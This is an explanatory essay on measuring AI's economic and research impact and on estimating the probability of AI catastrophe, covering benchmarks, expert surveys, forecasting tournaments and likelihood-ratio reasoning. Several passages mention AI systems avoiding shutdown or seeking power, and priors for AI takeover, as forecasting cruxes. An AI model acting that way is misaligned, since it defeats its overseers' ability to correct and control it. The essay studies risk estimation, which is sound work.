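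The Remote Labor Index (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI models on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Since each project has a price, the index can also express a model's results as money earned.

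GPT-5 matched or beat the professional on about 39% of GDPval tasks but completed only 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects to an acceptable standard. The best agent at the index's launch completed 2.5%. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 70.9% of GDPval tasks. All these scores are about a year old or more, so they are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

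The difference between GPT-5's two scores is more lasting evidence because it shows how much a score on "economically valuable work" depends on which tasks are chosen. Most GDPval tasks involve producing a document that a person could finish in a day, and the instructions include the background. The freelance projects are longer and often require video, three-dimensional models or many files that must fit together. Neither benchmark includes finding clients or responding when they change their minds.

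### Eight times the code

Companies can also look for the effects of AI in their own records, but activity is much easier to count than output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa worked out what this might mean for research, but stressed that the assumptions were his own and that some of his colleagues disagreed.

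Researchers do more than write code. Kwa used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, to combine coding with everything else. If AI speeds up only the coding, the formula gives

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding and U is the increase in each researcher's output. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

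Extra code may be useless without more of the other work, such as deciding which experiments to run. Kwa tried a more general formula that allows for this and got nearly the same answer, between 2.75 and 2.91 for a wide range of assumptions. If the other work were a complete bottleneck, researchers who divided their time sensibly would produce at most twice as much code, because any more would be wasted. The eightfold increase is therefore evidence against such a tight bottleneck, provided the code is worth writing.

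Research also needs computing power. Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research grows with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. We hold computing power fixed to isolate AI's effect on labour. A 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output then makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

The new code may also be worth less than the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines of code when they could use AI, with a wide interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa's colleagues at METR also use AI to generate tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that draws a map of a project's tasks. The table applies the two formulas to these possibilities. The last row is an illustration in which half of the remaining code has no value.

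| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Output per researcher | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| The same, and half of it is worthless | 2.2× | 1.5× | 1.2× |

Kwa thinks the higher rows are more likely. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026. AI was already writing most of the code, so long-winded AI code probably explains little of that rise. AI may also help with work other than coding. His central estimate for output per researcher is about 2.5 times.

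METR later produced a higher estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's capability index, whose steps may not represent equal gains in capability.

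Discoveries are closer to the goal of research than test results are. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined the history of records on seven problems in making algorithms more efficient, including compressing text, playing chess and training a small language model quickly. None showed a clear acceleration, although AI had contributed to the records in two. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, so the public records could miss a speed-up within those companies. The study did find clear changes in the pace of discovery for mathematics and security vulnerabilities.

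### Adoption, or one capable user

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes the world through adoption, which is much slower than progress in the laboratory. After a method is invented, someone has to turn it into a reliable product, and then organisations have to change their habits, rules and staff to use it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. On this view, a large jump in a benchmark score matters little until hospitals, law firms and factories work differently because of it.

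They also doubt that exams measure professional ability, since lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

This argument is strong when applied to economic benefits. The gain from a better diagnostic tool is roughly the gain per patient times the number of patients it is used on, so the total is zero if no hospital uses it.

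But some harms need only one capable user. Suppose 100 million people can use a model, and one in ten million of them wants to kill as many people as possible. That makes ten people, far too few to show up in adoption statistics, but a single success could be catastrophic. An attacker also doesn't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an attacker needs materials, skill and a way past the defences as well as a capable model. They would put most of the effort into those defences, and AI can help there too. But defence often depends on wide adoption. If hospitals take years to install better security and a criminal needs an afternoon to start using a new model, slow adoption makes the danger greater.

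AI companies are another exception, because they can adopt their own models without waiting for anyone else. At the start of 2026, the median user of coding agents among OpenAI's researchers used them only modestly. By mid-August, median use had risen to more than $600 worth a day.

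## Probability of catastrophe as a measure

Adoption statistics would miss the few users who might cause a catastrophe, so some researchers ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is. This probability is nicknamed p(doom), and the median answers in recent studies range from below 0.1% to about 50%. Much of that spread comes from people answering different questions.

### What an estimate has to specify

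A probability of catastrophe means little unless the forecaster specifies the event, the date by which it would occur, and the assumptions made about AI progress and how governments and companies will respond.

The estimated chance of catastrophe can depend heavily on what counts as one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming no new precautions, they put the chance above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that another expert panel made in May and June 2026. It defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2030, even assuming rapid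 progress. Some of the gap may come from differences between the panels, but the second definition requires about 800 million deaths, while the first includes events that cause more than $100 billion in losses and kill no one.

We also cannot add up the 24 separate estimates. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 were the same disaster described in different ways, the chance could be as low as 10%.

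The institute's panel also shows how much the estimates depend on the date and the pace of progress. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
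|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who quotes "the experts' estimate" from this panel could honestly choose any of six numbers, and the largest is 125 times the smallest.

The estimates also depend on policy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study of 272 experts, reports a second set of answers that assume organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

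### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

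| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Width of the middle half | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 19 points | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 29 points | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 19.9 points | 14.4% |

The mean is far above the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. A journalist could accurately report the first row as either 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean).

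The question in the second row got a higher mean answer than the question about all causes, which is odd. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end or permanently disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. One plausible reason is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

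Only 15% of the people invited took part, so critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". It adds that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result, but it also means many answers came from people who had barely considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

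A different group can give a very different answer to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event, surveyed before it began. These people chose to attend an event on the subject, so they are not a random sample.

The format of the answer may matter even more. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates who gave the chance of human extinction as a percentage had a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts doubts that the effect would be nearly so large among AI researchers, because those who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. That argument is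 reasonable, but confirming it would require running the same experiment on researchers.

### What happened when the two sides argued

Survey respondents spend a few minutes on the question and never have to defend their answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was meant to improve on this. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions) made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Since nobody could wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, they also paid participants for correctly predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

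The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people on either side changed their minds over four months of argument, even among the most active participants. It also reports that people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that part of each estimate reflects a general view of how fragile the world is rather than anything about AI.

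Readers of the full results pointed to differences between the experts and the superforecasters who took part. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Over half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next study, in April and May 2023, had fewer participants and a narrower subject. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, all experts. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's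 fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. These three may not have changed their view of the technology, so a government that relaxed because of their lower estimates would be removing the reason they had lowered them.

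The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether the evaluators now called METR would find that AI models had dangerous autonomous abilities, including the ability to avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so even a test result they had agreed in advance was important would leave almost all of the disagreement in place.

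The two groups disagreed mostly because of more general beliefs. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. But when the institute asked about the next thousand years and also counted large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and severity.

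### The case against using the numbers for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise but objects to governments acting on them. A government that restricts what people can do owes them a justification they can examine, and a probability isn't one unless something supports it. That support could come from past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

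Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call the reference class. AI has never caused an extinction, so an estimate of that risk needs a substitute reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor think the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

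Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects such substitutes anyway, as a starting point that people can adjust. They include what happens to existing species when a much more intelligent one appears, and known threats to humanity such as asteroids and supernovae. His priors for human extinction by 2070 from superhuman AI range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4% depending on the method. His priors for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control range from 5% to 60%.

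The usual objection is that this becomes "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that we at least learn which ones a high or low estimate depends on. The averages do differ widely between classes. Known extinction threats average 0.005%, while the species comparison averages 6.7%, or 0.5% using a geometric mean of the same data.

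His class of threatening inventions shows how much can depend on a choice that nobody can verify. No invention has yet wiped us out, so the observed rate is zero. He combines this record with a standard statistical starting assumption, which gives a risk of

0.5 / (n + 1)

for the next threatening invention, where n is the number of earlier ones. If we count seven earlier inventions as threatening, the risk is about 6%. If we count 81, it is about 0.6%.

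The exercise, which Freitas-Groff calls rough, makes it hard to dismiss the danger as negligible by default. But its range spans a factor of more than 1,600, which supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about precision.

A theory can sometimes replace past cases as the basis for estimating a probability. No one has recorded a large asteroid causing a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the main unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. The usual reply is to split the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. This shows where people disagree, but they still have to rely on judgment to estimate most of the steps.

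One reader of the essay pointed out that, in the asteroid example, the probability of disaster would be close to zero if we were certain to deflect the asteroid, but we would still need to deflect it. Policymakers therefore need to know the risk with and without a given precaution. For AI, it is hard even to define a world without precautions, because companies make their systems more controllable to sell them.

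### Why nobody can check the forecasts

That leaves the forecasters' judgement, and years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of whose judgement is better. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 3%, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the second gave it 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the ten quiet years are on the first view than on the second, is therefore about 1.23. If we began by trusting both views equally, we should now be about 55% confident in the lower estimate. The ratio would reach 20 only after about 147 quiet years.

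A decade without a catastrophe is evidence against very high estimates of risk. Ten safe years have a probability of about 11% if the annual risk is 20%, and about 90% if it is 1%, so they favour the lower estimate by a factor of more than eight. But these calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. If the danger begins only when AI becomes far more capable than people, safe years before then are almost no evidence either way.

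Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't trust forecasters' estimates of catastrophe just because they have done best on other questions, since ordinary scores hardly penalise someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse using the Brier score, or about a hundred million using a logarithmic score.

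These numbers are so large mainly because few of the imagined events are rare. A test of rare events would be much more efficient. If 300 independent events each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen, and that result is about 20 times as probable on the correct forecasts as on forecasts of 1% for each event. So researchers could detect people who habitually exaggerate small risks, contrary to the essay's claim that this is undetectable. They still couldn't be sure that someone who is accurate about, say, earthquakes and plane crashes is also accurate about AI.

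Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside why forecasters might guess too low, arguing that those who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof.

### Decisions without a reliable number

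Governments have to guess at the probability of catastrophe anyway because, as AI Impacts points out, a decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on how its benefits and harms will turn out. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On a simple cost-benefit calculation, the rule is worth having if the chance without it is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no one has written down a probability.

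This calculation doesn't require a precise estimate. The tournament's median superforecaster and median AI expert differed about eightfold on the probability of extinction, but both put it above 0.1%, so both should support a rule that breaks even at that probability. Their disagreement would matter for a much more expensive rule that was worthwhile only above 2%. One sceptic in the 2023 project similarly wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

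Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also an uncertain forecast about an unprecedented event. A reader of their essay objected that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that a good policy should work in that case too.

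This reply doesn't answer their point about legitimacy. The fact that every policy implies some probability doesn't show that a survey median is the right one, or that it justifies overriding people who reject it.

### How the forecasters have done so far

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the eventual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

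The experts' higher estimates of extinction are not necessarily more reliable. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and their accuracy over all the questions was nearly identical. More importantly, participants' accuracy so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two crude rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This is a reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's p(doom), at least on questions like these. However, taking the median won't correct a mistaken assumption about AI that everyone shares.

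Reciprocal scoring favours the lower estimates of risk, which came from participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They form a small community and have often discussed forecasting with one another, so their advantage may only reflect knowing each other's opinions.

### Too coarse for a single release

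Comparisons between estimates in the same study are more trustworthy than the individual estimates. An expert who exaggerates the risk in a slow scenario probably exaggerates it in a rapid one too, so part of the error cancels when we compare them. The 2026 panel's fivefold difference by 2050 is therefore decent evidence that experts consider rapid progress more dangerous, though the size of the difference may partly reflect respondents' feeling that a more dramatic scenario calls for a bigger number. Estimates also reveal disagreements that vague words hide. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, about a thousand times higher than Narayanan and Kapoor would accept for a techno-optimist.

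These estimates can't show the effect of one new model. Grace and colleagues ran nearly the same survey in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. Researchers' forecast of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median probability they gave to extinction or disempowerment from AI advances stayed at 5%, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. The standard error of the change in the mean is about 1.9 points, so a true rise of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

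A single release would presumably change the risk by much less. If it added a tenth of a percentage point, researchers would need about 830,000 respondents before the release and as many again afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, given how scattered these answers are. Asking the same people twice would require far fewer, because the fixed differences in their outlooks would cancel out. But someone who thinks in steps of 5% or 10% won't report a change of a tenth of a point, and rival models and political news from the same month could usually change the answers too.

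## How much one advance should change the estimated risk

Surveys are too coarse to detect the effect of a single release, but we can still work out roughly how much a release should change someone's estimate of the risk. An advance can change the risk itself, for example by giving attackers a tool they lacked. It can also be evidence about an existing risk, such as the risk that AI will soon outstrip people's ability to control it. People often confuse these two effects, but an advance can have either one without the other.

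### Cause without evidence, and evidence without cause

Suppose a developer announces in April that it will publish a powerful model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) on 1 June. Everyone knows what the model can do and believes the announcement. On 1 June, attackers get a model whose safeguards they can remove, so the world is more dangerous than it would have been if the developer had changed its mind. But a forecaster who estimated the chance of catastrophe in May should give the same figure in June, having already taken the release into account.

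METR's assessment of Anthropic is close to the opposite case. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz reports that this led many people to expect very powerful AI sooner. But the speed-up had begun before METR described it, and describing it presumably added little to the danger. It is less clear how much readers should have changed their estimates, because METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

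An advance can increase the danger and still lower the estimated risk. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have taken METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than usual, but GPT-5 and the other large models of 2025 brought no very large jump. An attacker could probably get more help from GPT-5 than from its predecessor, but anyone who had feared an eight-hour time horizon by August now had a reason to think the fastest scenarios less likely.

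### The likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is on the way to an AI catastrophe, and then a new model passes some test. Beforehand, they would have put the probability of a pass at 0.6 if the world is on the way to catastrophe and 0.4 if it is not.

Imagine 1,000 worlds that fit this description. In 100 of them catastrophe is coming, and the model passes in 60 of those. In the other 900, it passes in 360. So the model passes in 420 worlds, and catastrophe is coming in 60 of them, or 14.3%. If the model had failed, we would be in one of the other 580 worlds, and catastrophe is coming in 40 of those, or 6.9%.

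The likelihood ratio here is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, which is again a probability of 14.3%.

Now suppose that nearly everyone expected the model to pass, with a probability of 0.95 if the world is heading for catastrophe and 0.93 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so a pass raises the estimated risk from 10% to only 10.2%. Even an impressive gain should change the estimate very little if people expected it either way. A failure would have changed the estimate more, lowering it to 7.4%, but there was only a 7% chance of one.

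Surprise alone isn't enough to change the estimated risk either. If a result had a 2% chance of happening whether or not catastrophe was coming, it would be surprising, but the estimate would stay at 10%.

Multiplying likelihood ratios for results that share a cause is also a mistake, because it counts the same evidence more than once. If a new model beats its predecessor on ten coding benchmarks, the ten results are mostly one piece of evidence that the model is better at coding.

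The possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the old one. In the first example, 42% of 14.3% plus 58% of 6.9% comes to 10%, the old estimate. Someone who expects the next release to raise their estimate on average should therefore raise it now.

### Forecasts that progress overtook

Forecasts that people wrote down before a result are a better record of what they expected than their memories, because once we know a result, we can easily believe we expected it all along.

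In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with roughly an 80% chance of it being under 40 hours. The record was then just under five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she chose a higher number because progress might have sped up. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

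The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was only weak evidence that progress had sped up. Greenblatt put the historical doubling time at about 210 days and the 2025 doubling time at about 135. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the previous record-holder, so the slower trend implied a horizon of about 6.2 hours and the faster one about 7.1. Both are far below 12 hours but inside METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By a rough calculation, the result was at most 1.6 times as likely under the faster trend as under the slower one, so someone who had thought the two trends equally likely should have moved to at most about 62% for the faster one.

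Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally. She gave weight to Opus 4.6's success, at least some of the time, on 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours.

By November, according to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is well above Cotra's January median and roughly at the top of her likely range, but less than half her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Still, it suggests that a surprised forecaster can overcorrect.

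Most forecasters made the same kind of mistake as Cotra did in January. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts, including his own, with outcomes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave this only a 5% chance of happening that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September.

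Todd attributes his early misses partly to forecasting a compromise between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Once a forecaster has fully adopted the faster trend, another model that matches it gives them no new reason to change their forecast.

How surprising a result is depends on what a person expected. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing people within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Progress that stunned most researchers was therefore slightly slower than readers of *AI 2027* had reason to expect, so those readers should have lowered their risk estimates rather than raised them.

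A surprising advance in capability affects an estimate of catastrophe risk only indirectly, through several steps. Suppose the mathematics result persuades someone to double their probability of rapid AI progress, from 20% to 40%, with slow progress as the only alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress. On those figures, the person's estimate of the overall risk rises from 1.8% to 2.6%. That is a sizeable increase, but it requires a large change in their beliefs about AI.

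### Which events would change forecasters' minds

If most results are weak evidence, it would help to know in advance which ones would be strong. The value of information of a question is how much its answer is likely to change a person's beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute measures it with

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

where U is the outcome we ultimately care about, such as extinction, and c is the event that might change our minds. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

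KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

An event scores well only if it has a real chance of happening and would change the estimate a lot. The highest possible score is the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. Dividing an event's score by this maximum gives the share of the uncertainty about U that finding out whether the event happens should remove on average. That share is 2.2% for the test in the first example above and 0.09% for the test that nearly everyone expected the model to pass.

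Decision analysts usually define value of information more narrowly, as how much the information would improve a choice. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 8%. At 10%, a government should adopt it. If the government can first see the result of the 0.6-against-0.4 test, it will drop the rule after a failure, because a failure lowers the chance to 6.9%. Seeing the result before deciding is therefore worth about $80 million. But if the rule were worth adopting above 5%, the government would adopt it whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing to this decision.

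*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute looked for informative questions about extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would substantially change their estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event became a branching point in a tree that ended in extinction or survival.

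The team turned these ideas into 75 yes-or-no questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters scored all 75, spending about a minute on each. The team then asked them to spend about 20 minutes on each of 13 shortlisted questions, and 11 experts answered random selections from the shortlist. For each question, both groups estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The superforecasters' starting estimates of extinction risk averaged about 0.25%, and the experts' averaged about 17%.

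The table shows how much each group would multiply its risk estimate, on average, if the event happened, and what share of the uncertainty finding out whether it happened would remove.

| Event | Superforecasters: multiplier | Uncertainty removed | Experts: multiplier | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel or the internet | 13 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
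| By 2030, an AI passes a Turing test (imitating a person in conversation) | 1.1 | 0.27% | 0.8 | 0.15% |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 23 | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, experts find AI very hard to align with human intentions, and politicians pay too little attention | 1.3 | 0.54% | 4.2 | 10% |
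| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and aligned | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.5 | 15% |

The Turing test is the closest thing in the table to a benchmark. Both groups thought an AI was about as likely as not to pass it by 2030, so they would have learned something from the result, but they didn't think the result had much bearing on extinction. The superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm, and the experts found it more informative to ask whether anyone had managed to align AI.

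In the last row, the same event moves the two groups' risk estimates in opposite directions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned, highly capable AI in 2070 as a sign that there would be no highly capable AI at all.

These numbers depend on the answers of a few people. The superforecasters' multiplier of 13 comes mostly from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. On average, the others would hardly have changed their estimates. Only four to six experts answered each question, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues found that their questions for 2030 were about nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting websites, though the questions on those websites aren't chosen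 for how informative they are.

The institute also asked seven of the superforecasters about four warning signs in combination: the first, third and fourth events in the table, and a finding that pathogens capable of causing extinction would soon be cheap and practical to make. The group would multiply its estimate by about 11 if all four happened, and by about 0.3 if none did. Multiplying the four separate averages would have given a factor of more than a thousand. The institute calculated the combined figure differently, which explains part of the gap, but the warning signs also overlap. For example, if AI has killed a million people, developers have probably already had to shut down a dangerous system.

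### From conditional to causal forecasts

An event in a conditional tree doesn't have to cause the outcome. Developers who shut down a power-seeking system presumably make the world a little safer, but both groups would raise their risk estimates on hearing of it, because it would show that such systems exist.

Alexander uses an election to illustrate the problem. Forecasters might correctly say that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. But a bad economy may be the reason the Democrats win, so the forecast doesn't show that electing them would hurt the economy. Similarly, forecasters might expect more danger in worlds where a company releases a very strong model in March, mainly because AI is advancing quickly everywhere in those worlds. Postponing the release because of that forecast might reduce the danger very little.

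One solution is to forecast every combination of the relevant conditions and compare cases that differ only in the release. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but not for AI forecasters, which now match top humans on ordinary questions. About a year ago, the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. It is now testing causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast, so success in the game would only be preliminary evidence.

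### Advances that raise both capability and safety

The net effect of an advance is hard to estimate when it helps both attackers and defenders. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of building a weapon, and defenders have a 20% chance of failing to contain it, so the risk is 2%. A new model raises the attacker's chance to 15%, which raises the risk to 3%. Once hospitals and laboratories have adopted the model, the defenders' chance of failure falls to 12% and the risk falls to 1.8%, slightly lower than before the advance.

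Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, discuss the same problem in safety research. A more intelligent model may avoid more accidents but may also do more damage if someone directs it at a harmful goal. They use the term "capabilities externality" for any general capability that safety work adds to a model. One of their examples is training a model on users' preferences, which can make it more capable because users prefer smarter models.

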